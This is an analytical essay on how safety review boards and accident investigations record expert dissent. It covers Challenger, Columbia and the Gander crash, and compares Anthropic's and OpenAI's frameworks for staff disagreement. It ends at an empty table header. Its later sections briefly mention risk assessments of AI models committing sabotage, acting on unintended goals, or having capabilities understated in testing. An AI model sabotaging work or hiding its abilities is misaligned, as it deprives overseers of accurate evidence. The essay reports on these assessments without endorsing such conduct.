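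The committee also worried about lone extreme estimates. In an earlier study, one expert had been certain that earthquakes of the most destructive category could occur throughout a large region. On a panel of five with equal weights, that view counts for one fifth, and a very high estimate can dominate the result of a hazard calculation. The committee suggested asking the expert how many colleagues would agree. If the expert said that no other expert in a hundred would, the view should get a weight of 1/100. Giving the highest of the five reviewers' estimates the same weight would reduce their mean from 4.8 to 1.19 percent, and the system would pass.

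This rule would be dangerous if a board applied it to every lone dissenter. Someone who alone has seen a piece of evidence is also unrepresentative, and a board that relied on a head count of colleagues would discard that evidence. The committee guards against this by giving all the experts the same data before they make their estimates, and by treating people as outliers only if they also cannot support their view with solid data or reasoning. However, the facilitators and the rest of the panel judge whether the reasoning is solid, so the dissenter still has to persuade the people who disagree.

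The Department of Energy had dealt with a real case of this kind in 1992. Input from one of Livermore's experts on how shaking weakens with distance, identified as AE5, had a large effect on the results, especially at sites on rock. In DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), a working group left out AE5's input when it calculated a correction to the average hazard. By then AE5 had changed the model, and Livermore's preliminary new results for the Savannah River site in South Carolina were much lower. The group took the lower results as support for its choice. But other experts had also revised their estimates, and the new study treated random variation differently, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier result was due to AE5.

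The NRC's 2018 guidelines changed how analysts treat a view with little support. Analysts now aim to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the spread of views around it and the outer limits. They must leave out an indefensible view and document why, rather than include it at a low weight to look inclusive. A panel of peer reviewers follows the study and must confirm in a closing letter that the team considered the competing views and justified its choices. Under these rules, the analysts would either give the fifth reviewer's view weight in the calculation or explain in writing why they left it out.

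According to the guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, and experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. The method is also expensive. In 1997 the committee expected sponsors of the most important studies to be able to spend a million dollars or more. A launch team with twelve hours left could not run such a study, but it could ask each engineer for a numerical estimate and the reasons for it.

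### Experiments on groups that disagree

All these procedures rely on a board using what its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985) ran the classic experiment on whether groups do so, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They had groups of four students choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. The other two each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

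When every member had read all the information, 15 of 18 groups chose candidate A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members got the same two. Each group still had the full description between them, and the researchers had warned members that their information might differ, but only seven of these groups chose A. Discussion mostly strengthened the preferences members already had, and afterward they remembered more of the good points of the candidate their group had chosen.

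Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they arranged the information to make two members lean toward candidate B and two toward C. Two of the 17 such groups that reached a decision chose A, compared with five of the 21 in which everyone's information favoured B. The difference was not statistically significant. Disagreement may not have helped because both sides were arguing for the wrong candidate, so nobody had a reason to bring up A's good points.

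Lone dissenters did worse. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups started with three members against one, and the dissenter's candidate never won. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them, and the other group chose someone nobody had supported at first. The majority was right in some of these groups, but the fifth reviewer should not expect to win by discussion alone.

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes a later experiment that gave group members a common goal and paid them for good decisions, so they had more reason to try hard than students choosing an imaginary president. Most groups still chose the worse option. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when their information was split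 this way. Larger groups spent a greater share of their discussion on what everyone already knew, so adding members to a board may not help. Researchers design these tasks to make first impressions misleading, so real boards probably do better on average. The studies are most relevant when one specialist has a fact that the rest of the board lacks.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether a board can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people discussed how much compensation to award in a case. The other participants' messages were preprogrammed. Two of them always agreed with the real participant that the award should be low, while a third either agreed or argued for a high award. When the third disagreed, the real participant learned either that this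 person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for their original view.

A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), counted and graded the solutions participants proposed. A real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argued that a majority draws its power from unanimity, so one challenger frees other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

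However, *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Nemeth compared devil's advocates with real dissenters. An assigned critic is probably better than none. But the critics also caused more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out, according to the study. Their benefit may also shrink when the useful information is harder to uncover.

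### Choosing a rule

The friction is one argument for consensus. People who have all agreed to a decision share ownership of it and are more likely to carry it out properly. Consensus pushes a board to resolve a problem, as the heat shield review did, rather than outvote the person who raised it. It also produces one clear instruction, whereas a plant operator who receives two conflicting opinions may follow whichever is more convenient.

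But the pressure to agree may fall mostly on the person with the least power. *Joseph Ellin's Commentary on "Dissent About Nuclear Safety"* discusses an invented case in which Alison, the junior member of a nuclear plant's safety committee, doubts an assumption behind the plan to keep running a substandard heat exchanger. The others want to approve the plan, and there is pressure to make the recommendation unanimous. If Alison gives in, the committee will reach consensus without learning anything more about the heat exchanger. Ellin says an engineer's job is to give her best professional judgement.

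Another commentary on such committees, from the Online Ethics Center, compares them to a court where the justices vote, one circulates a draft opinion, and the others send back objections. Some justices change their votes after reading the full argument. Discussion can therefore continue after a committee votes and records a minority view, if the majority reads the dissent while it can still change its own text.

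Requiring unanimity creates the most risk of deadlock, because every member has a veto. Deadlock matters little when doing nothing is safe, as it is when a rocket is still on the pad, but it matters a great deal when the dangerous thing is already happening. A board that needed unanimity to shut down a running reactor would leave it running whenever one member disagreed. So a board might reasonably require full agreement to start something dangerous and much less agreement to stop it.

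People can also dissent for strategic reasons. Under a unanimity rule, a member can hold out for an unrelated concession. Where a board records dissents, a cautious member could object to everything, since colleagues will remember the objection if there is an accident and probably forget it otherwise. Requiring a signed reason makes this harder, but it takes many decisions to tell from a track record whether a reviewer overstates risk. If a reviewer always estimates a 20 percent chance of failure and the estimate is always accurate, there is still about an 11 percent chance that ten systems in a row will work. For twenty in a row the chance is about 1 percent, but few boards make twenty comparable decisions about a catastrophic risk.

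Group decisions also dilute responsibility. When everyone has agreed, no one in particular has accepted the risk. A recorded vote only partly solves this, because the majority still shares the blame. A single decider is clearly responsible, as NASA's Administrator was for STS-121 and as OpenAI's leaders are when they rule on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But if the advisers send up only an agreed summary, the decider may be no better informed than the managers above those on the Challenger teleconference. In the case of the five reviewers, the decider should receive all five estimates and the fifth reviewer's reasons in that reviewer's own words.

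## Minority reports in accident investigations

A member of an accident board who does not accept all of its findings can write a separate statement, called a minority report. Accident boards start work after the harm is done, whereas launch boards have to decide before anyone knows what will happen. Disagreement on an accident board therefore can't delay a flight, and the board has less need for consensus. Its members usually come from outside the organisation they are investigating, and they normally publish their disagreements. Minority reports are easier to check than most recorded dissent, because both sides' arguments are public and later events sometimes show who was right.

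### Separate statements and appended comments

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Its staff investigate and draft the report. The board's members, five when every seat is filled, then vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. A member can file a dissenting statement, or a concurring one that accepts the outcome but adds to it or gives different reasons. The board publishes these statements with the report. They come from the members, so they don't show whether the investigators disagreed among themselves.

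In the NTSB's 2010 report on a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York, which killed 50 people, the members disagreed on a narrow point. They agreed that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning and that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots. The chairman, Deborah Hersman, wrote separately that fatigue had contributed to the crash. Two other members, Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt, thought the evidence too weak to support that conclusion. Readers can therefore distinguish the agreed facts from the members' judgement.

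The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the international rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. The country running an investigation sends its draft report to the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and to any others that took part in the investigation. They have 60 days to comment. The investigating country must then either include the substance of a comment in the report or, if the commenting country prefers, append the comment. Only technical points on which the countries could not agree belong in the appendix.

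Annex 13 gives governments, but not individual investigators, the right to have their comments included in an accident report, and governments have interests to protect. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, the NTSB wanted the Ethiopian report to cover the crew's actions more fully. The Ethiopian investigators did not include its comments, so the NTSB published them in December 2022. The NTSB may have been right, but the aircraft was American, so the United States had an interest in the findings.

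### Feynman's estimate of the shuttle's risk

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, signed its report and also wrote his own appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he reported that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

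Feynman tested the figures against experience. The range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he did not think anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials had objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

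Feynman counted perhaps 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engines were improving. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 engine flights, and the chance of a surprise on each is 1 in 500, before adding the problems NASA already knew about.

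The division between engineers and managers was less clear than his opening contrast suggests, because engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, also gave an unrealistically low chance of failure, 1 in 10,000. NASA management put it at 1 in 100,000, NASA's own engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

Feynman also explained how officials had remained optimistic despite the evidence. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

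The commission printed Feynman's analysis as an appendix in the second volume of its report and did not publish a rebuttal. Feynman later wrote in a memoir that he had threatened to take his name off the report unless the appendix appeared unaltered. The main report's account of the O-rings was compatible with his.

The shuttle's later record supports Feynman's view. NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions after Challenger and lost one, Columbia. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least one loss in 110 flights was 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 67 percent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it was about 0.1 percent. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, so the later shuttles were not quite the vehicle Feynman had assessed, but the managers' figure is still very hard to defend.

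Publishing the appendix did less to change NASA's practice. In 2003 the Columbia board found "little to no progress" over two decades toward an integrated analysis of the shuttle's risk. The appendix did make the engineers' estimate public, with enough of the reasoning for a reader to repeat the calculation.

### The Columbia supplement

Brigadier General Duane Deal of the US Air Force, one of the Columbia board's 13 members, agreed with its account of the accident but worried that it had been too gentle about other dangers. The board made 29 recommendations but listed some problems only as "observations", which Deal expected NASA to ignore. In a supplement in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume II* (2003), he made 14 more recommendations, several of which the board had listed only as observations.

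One of the problems Deal described concerned the rings that attach the boosters to the fuel tank. Tests had found that the metal in some rings was weaker than the safety requirements allowed. Shortly before Columbia's last flight, an official had waived the required safety factor of 1.4 to keep to the launch schedule. Deal also reported that a manager at the Kennedy Space Center discouraged quality inspectors from making unscheduled checks and threatened people who made them, even after an inspector found a part marked "ground test only" installed on an orbiter.

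Deal wrote that he did not intend to refute any part of the main report. According to CBS News' *Shuttle Board Member*, the supplement had started as a minority opinion about a week earlier, and many other members then supported it. Deal thought that someone had "deleted or diluted or recharacterized" some of the material. The chairman, Harold Gehman, said the editors had cut the report from 1,000 pages to 248 and had to leave many things out. Both accounts could be true, since editors cutting 750 pages still have to decide which problems matter least. The board did not rebut Deal's points, but it printed a notice that the later volumes did not necessarily reflect its opinion and that Volume I took precedence.

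Deal's prediction was too pessimistic. In its final return-to-flight plan, NASA (2007) answered all 27 observations as well as his 14 recommendations. For example, it approved $3.3 million in May 2004 to control corrosion on the orbiters, which covered one of the observations Deal wanted to promote. NASA might have done this anyway, or partly because a board member had complained in public. The supplement's effect is clearer for problems that the main report had left out. One was that finished booster segments could wait up to 12 days at a railhead in Utah, guarded only by cameras and occasional patrols. NASA had to answer that point because Deal had published it. However, its plan describes every item as "addressed and dispositioned", which can mean that NASA considered a suggestion and turned it down.

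None of the hazards on Deal's list destroyed another shuttle. That doesn't show he was wrong to raise them, particularly if NASA fixed some of them.

### Seven members of the Return to Flight Task Group

NASA set up the Return to Flight Task Group in July 2003 to check its work on the 15 recommendations that the Columbia board wanted completed before the next launch. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) found that NASA had met the intent of 12. The other three concerned foam and other debris from the fuel tank, hardening the orbiter against impacts, and repairing it in orbit. Discovery flew from July 26 to August 9, 2005, and the full report came out on August 17.

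An annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* contained ten sets of observations by individual members. The best remembered is a statement by seven of them, including a former astronaut and a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They accepted that the improvements were real but argued that a list of completed recommendations gave too flattering a picture. They thought that NASA's leaders had failed to set requirements, hold anyone accountable or assess the shuttle's overall risk.

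Their best evidence was a list of 15 successive launch dates, most of them only a few months away when NASA set them. Engineers kept choosing whatever they could finish in time, and several told the group they would have chosen differently had they known the shuttle would be grounded for two years. NASA picked a material for repairing heat-shield tiles because it would be available soon, and picked sensors for inspecting the heat shield before it knew how small a hole the sensors had to detect.

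Crippen and colleagues also criticised the computer models of falling debris, which included separate models of how foam would break off, how it would travel and what it would do to the heat shield. Most gave a single figure with no range, although each model's errors fed into the next. NASA had also tried to encourage people to speak up. "More people were talking," they wrote, "but not many more were listening," and the efforts had made little difference to decisions.

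Griffin, the Administrator, had asked for the statement to go into the report because leaving it out would have made the agency look unwilling to hear criticism. He denied its claim that he had personally stopped a launch planned for May. William Readdy, who had led the return-to-flight effort, was angrier. He told Government Executive, in *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005), that the seven had left their criticism out of the summary NASA received before the launch and rewritten it after liftoff. He called this "second guessing in the extreme". Crippen and colleagues maintained that they had written all their observations before the launch. The last entry in their list of launch dates is from July 16, ten days before liftoff, which fits their account but does not rule out later editing.

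The group's co-chairman, Richard Covey, stressed that these were personal views, but he partly agreed with the seven. WUTC (2005) reported that he thought NASA was accepting risk appropriately but might have done better to rank the board's recommendations than to promise to carry out all of them. Crippen and colleagues had made the same point.

The flight gave some support to the seven, who had complained that NASA chose its fixes without understanding the physics of foam loss. As Malik reported in *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* (2005), engineers had expected the largest piece of debris from the tank to weigh about a tenth of a pound. The piece of foam that came off weighed nearly a pound. NASA later traced it to a failure mode nobody had recognised, probably caused by changes in pressure and temperature as crews filled the tank. But the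 whole group had already found that NASA had not solved the debris problem, so the foam loss does not favour the seven over their colleagues on that point. It also can't settle whether the leadership was weak.

The statement had no obvious effect. NASA grounded the shuttle again and removed the foam ramps, but the lost foam was reason enough for that. The statement came out after the launch it criticised, so the people deciding whether to fly did not have it. Whoever is right about the editing, it would have been more useful in June, before the launch.

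### The split over the Gander crash

On December 12, 1985, a chartered Arrow Air DC-8 crashed just after takeoff from Gander, Newfoundland, killing its crew of eight and 248 American soldiers returning from peacekeeping duty. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board took three years to report and split five to four. The majority thought the most probable cause was ice on the wings, which had made the aircraft stall.

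In a separate report, *Dissenting Opinion* (Bobbitt, Filotas and colleagues, 1988), the four others argued that there was no ice on the aircraft, that it had not stalled, and that the crew were competent and alert. They thought that a fire in flight, possibly following an explosion, had disabled the aircraft, an explanation the majority had rejected. Because the passengers were soldiers, an explosion also raised the possibility of sabotage, so the two reports implied very different responses.

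The government asked Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, to review the evidence. In July 1989 he found that it did not support the majority's conclusions about the cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Judge Rejects New Gander Crash Probe*. He did not adopt the minority's explanation either. He advised against a new investigation because it would reach "the same lonely result", since there were no survivors to question and much of the evidence had burned. No later evidence has settled the question.

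By then the board was losing its role. In March 1989 another jet crashed after takeoff at Dryden, Ontario, and within three weeks the government had appointed a judge to investigate. In 1990 the new Transportation Safety Board of Canada replaced the old board. The split was probably not the only reason, since the new board also covered ships, railways and pipelines. But the old board could hardly have kept the public's confidence after nearly half its members rejected its main finding on the country's worst air disaster and a judge then concluded that the evidence did not support that finding.

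### When publishing a disagreement helps

The Gander dissent did the most damage of the four and may also have been the most necessary. If Estey was right, the majority had published a cause that its evidence could not support. If the four dissenting members had kept quiet, the board would have kept its authority, and the public would have had more confidence in that cause than it deserved. Some of the harm that people attribute to a minority report comes from the weakness of the majority's case.

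Still, the other three cases suggest that a separate statement does less harm when it does not dispute the main finding. Readers could accept everything in the Challenger and Columbia reports and still learn from Feynman's or Deal's additions. In the Gander case, they had to accept one report or the other, or neither. The vote split also matters, because readers can treat one member's addition as a specialist's concern, but not a dissent by four of nine members.

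A minority report also adds more when it makes claims that others can check. NASA could respond specifically to Feynman's count of rocket failures and Deal's list of suspect parts. It had much less to answer in the claim that leadership was weak, which Readdy could dismiss as hindsight. The Gander dissenters did make factual claims, but there was not enough evidence in the wreckage to settle them, so publication led to a dispute that nobody could resolve.

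Disagreement about the cause of a crash can also weaken a board's safety recommendations, because an airline that dislikes them can point out that the board was divided. *Commission of Inquiry into the Air Ontario Crash at Dryden, Ontario* (Moshansky, 1992) found that ice and snow on the wings had kept the aircraft from climbing. This is not evidence of ice at Gander, but it shows why crews should check their wings for ice whatever happened there. All nine board members could have signed a recommendation that crews do so, even while disagreeing about the cause of the Gander crash.

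## What AI developers' safety frameworks provide for staff disagreement

Unlike an accident board, which usually investigates another organisation, an AI developer judges its own models under a safety framework that it wrote and can change. Anthropic and OpenAI both let employees report that the company has broken its framework. But neither framework promises a written answer to an employee who disagrees with a safety determination without alleging a breach, whereas the NRC and NASA both do in some form. Anthropic comes closer, because it asks staff to criticise its risk reports and sends the criticism to the people who approve the reports.

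### From staff comments to Anthropic's board

The rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, a written assessment of the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. It prepares each report in four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
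2. The company asks staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks some trusted outsiders too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models.
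4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the staff comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps to choose the board.

Anthropic's chief executive can reject a criticism but still has to pass it on to the directors. Such a requirement would have made a difference before the Challenger launch, when the managers who rejected the engineers' objection could also keep it from their superiors. The policy does not specify whether the directors get the comments in full or in summary, though "internal feedback" most naturally means the comments themselves.

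The directors normally see the comments after the decision, so if they disagree, they can question it but would have to reverse it rather than prevent it. The exception is when a report relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. Presumably they would read the staff comments first, but the policy doesn't state this.

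Anthropic "may" use employees' comments to improve a report, but it has no duty to reply to employees who comment, explain why it rejected a comment, record who disagreed, or publish any of this material. The policy's changelog lists a change in version 3.1 (April 2026) to how Anthropic uses internal feedback, and describes the revision as mostly a clarification.

The policy also has no way to mark a comment as a dissent. NASA distinguishes an engineer who disagrees with a decision but accepts it from one who formally objects. In Anthropic's procedure, a biologist who thinks the report's main conclusion is wrong submits comments the same way as a colleague who wants a clearer graph. A careful chief executive would notice the difference, but would first have to find the objection among the other comments.

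### Releases between reports

Anthropic's risk reports may come six months apart rather than with each new model. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a shorter analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

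The four steps apply to risk reports, but the policy has no similar requirement that staff get to comment on a shorter analysis or a system card. An engineer who objects to a particular release may therefore have no formal occasion to object until after the model is out. NASA's rules have a similar problem, because a program can proceed while a dissent is still being escalated, but at NASA a dissent can start as soon as someone makes the decision.

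If Anthropic has started using a new model internally since its last report, and the model is risky enough for a report to cover it, then in the next report the company must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. Someone whose warning has come true would have a good case for being mentioned, but the policy doesn't require it.

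### Who sees the evidence

Staff need to see the evidence behind a safety determination to disagree with it properly. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share the complete risk report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy requires it to share the complete report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with the rest. Anthropic explained that some information was both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

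This is a reasonable security measure, but it weakens the position of anyone outside the group. An employee who challenges the conclusion cannot know whether they are missing a fact that settles the matter. The policy does not specify who chooses the 200 people or require that they include those most likely to disagree. NRC managers have a similar influence over non-concurrences, because they help decide who goes on the concurrence list.

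Anthropic does give employees who can read the full risk report an informal role in checking what the public version leaves out. The company must get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the public version omits too much for readers to do so. The policy notes that the many employees with the full report will be able to raise concerns if they think the public version hides too much, but it does not specify where they should raise them.

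The outside reviewers have a much more clearly defined role than the staff. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to report publicly within 30 days on whether they disagree with any key claim, and why. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. An employee who ran the tests might raise the same disagreement more precisely, but the public might never hear of it.

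There are good reasons to treat outsiders and employees differently. Readers can trust an outsider's praise more than an employee's, and employees may write more frankly if they know their comments will stay private. These reasons explain why Anthropic might not publish every comment, but they are weaker reasons for not publishing a short, anonymous statement that some of its experts disagreed.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish reviews by its staff, but the company has published some internal ones. In autumn 2025 it released a review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, alongside a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the company's model Claude reviews the assessment of the risk that models act on unintended goals.

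Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise does not cover disclosing confidential information, so an employee who publicly calls a report wrong may not be allowed to share the evidence.

### Reporting that Anthropic broke its own policy

Firmer rules apply to noncompliance reports than to comments. Anthropic published its detailed rules for these reports in December 2025, in a policy on noncompliance and retaliation. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, that version let staff report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, and the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought that research partners and organisations that test models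 could probably use it too.

AIWI also pointed out that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic left other misconduct, including many breaches of the law, to policies it had not yet published.

Anthropic gave its staff the 2026 revision in February and published it on March 24. The revision introduced informal inquiries, which should help people who are unsure whether they have found a breach and do not want to accuse anyone.

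The Responsible Scaling Policy sets the minimum that these detailed rules must meet. Staff can report possible breaches by name or anonymously, and can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. It must also update the board every quarter on all reports, confirmed or not. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public. The policy also commits Anthropic to protecting staff from retaliation for reporting.

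The choice of recipients matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy and handles reports that someone has broken it, and these jobs can conflict. At least one recipient of a report about the officer's own conduct must be a board member. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decision on each risk report together with the officer.

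### A broken rule and a mistaken judgement

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why these reports cannot also serve as a channel for dissent. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. In the second case, progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

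The policy includes a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. An analyst who estimates the actual gain at 50 times would conclude that progress ran at log 50 / log 9, or about 1.8 times the normal rate. A colleague who estimates 90 times would get just over 2. Competent people could easily differ by that much, and they would also have to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI.

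In a company filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both judgements can be true because the one in the system card is about a single model, while the one in the filing is about where the research is going.

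An employee might already have been sure in August that the company had met the threshold. Under the policy, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is. An honest determination that turns out to have come too late does not break the policy, so the employee has no breach to report. This employee needs an answer from someone who understands the trend, has seen the internal data and can explain why the right estimate is 50 and not 90.

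A second employee finds that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, without consulting the board or the trust, approved a report that relied heavily on marginal risk. That would break a written rule, and an investigator could check most of the complaint against the approval records without knowing much about AI. An independent recipient, anonymity and protection from retaliation matter a great deal because the complaint accuses two senior people of ignoring a limit on their power.

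Neither channel would handle the other employee's complaint well. If the first employee filed a noncompliance report, the investigator could correctly find no breach, and the board would see one more unconfirmed report in its quarterly update. The board might conclude there was nothing to worry about, although nobody had examined the forecast. If the second employee commented on the risk report, the comment would go first to the two people the employee was accusing, and they would have no duty to investigate.

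Some disputes fall between the two. The filing was about expected progress, but the rule requiring an outside review depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. One employee might read the November determination as triggering that rule, while another might say the rule does not apply until a model crosses the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. An informal inquiry would be a sensible first step, but the policy has no appeal against the officer's reading.

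An employee might also consider a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a serious mistake, but changing the policy does not violate it. Before February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on the grounds that if one careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, but staff have no formal part in these changes.

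About once a year, Anthropic has to hire an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could check whether the company asked for staff comments and delivered them to the board. It would not check whether the comments were right, because the policy limits the review to procedure.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI relies more on a committee. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff test each model before release and compare the results with levels OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. They put the results in a capabilities report, along with anything that should affect their interpretation. The Safety Advisory Group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper research, such as testing by human experts.

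If the model needs safeguards, staff write a second report on how someone could use it to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limits on the information. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest fixes. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The company's leaders make the final decision.

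The people who write the two reports can record their doubts in them. A tester who thinks the results understate a model's abilities can say so in the capabilities report, under observations that affect interpretation. This is a useful place for dissent because the group has to read the report before it decides. But only the people who write the report can use it, and the framework has no rule against a manager cutting the passage.

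The framework's main text describes the advisory group as if it always had one opinion. It has no rule for voting or recording a minority view, and leaves the details of decision-making to an appendix. The leaders who make the final decision could therefore receive a recommendation to release without learning that two members out of seven had doubts.

The group's recommendation can become a recorded dissent if the leaders reject it. OpenAI documents the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Staff could therefore learn that the leaders had released a model against the group's advice, and roughly why the group had objected.

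The public might not learn that a recommendation was rejected, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major deployment and any decisive context, but not the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, but the framework's main text does not specify which documents the committee receives or whether anyone must tell it about a rejected recommendation. When OpenAI introduced the framework in December 2023, it gave the board the right to reverse decisions by the company's leaders. That right is more useful if the board knows when the leaders and their advisers have disagreed.

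OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. An employee's objection often contains such a condition, for example that the safeguards will fail if users find a particular way around them. If OpenAI included that condition in the justification, later staff would know what to watch for even if leaders had overruled the objection.

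But the framework does not require OpenAI to collect such objections. It lets the company ask independent experts for opinions to help the advisory group assess a release. It mentions employees as people who might detect a safety incident, which a response team then investigates. Those who can propose changes to the framework include the advisory group and the heads of several departments, but not staff in general.

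### Raising concerns at OpenAI

For everything else, the Preparedness Framework refers staff to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which the company published in October 2024. Any employee can use the policy to report a possible violation of the framework or to raise a concern "about its implementation". This wording is broader than Anthropic's, since an engineer who thinks the company applied the framework correctly on paper but badly in practice could reasonably count that as a concern about implementation.

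OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible noncompliance, and to correct any it confirms. Employees may also raise concerns that do not allege a breach, but OpenAI makes no similar promise about these, so nobody is required to decide whether they are right.

OpenAI's testing rules can turn some disagreements about judgement into claims of a breach. The company is supposed to test for dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. Suppose a biologist believes that a test understated a model's ability in biology. If the testers used a version that kept refusing to answer, the biologist can point to a broken rule, and the company has to investigate. If they used the right version but chose tasks that missed the model's real strengths, the biologist probably has only a disagreement about judgement, even though this mistake could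 be just as dangerous.

### The five questions side by side

The table covers the five questions for each route. "No rule" means the framework does not settle the question, although the company may have a practice or a more detailed internal policy.

| Question | Anthropic: comment on a risk report | Anthropic: noncompliance report | OpenAI: concern about the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
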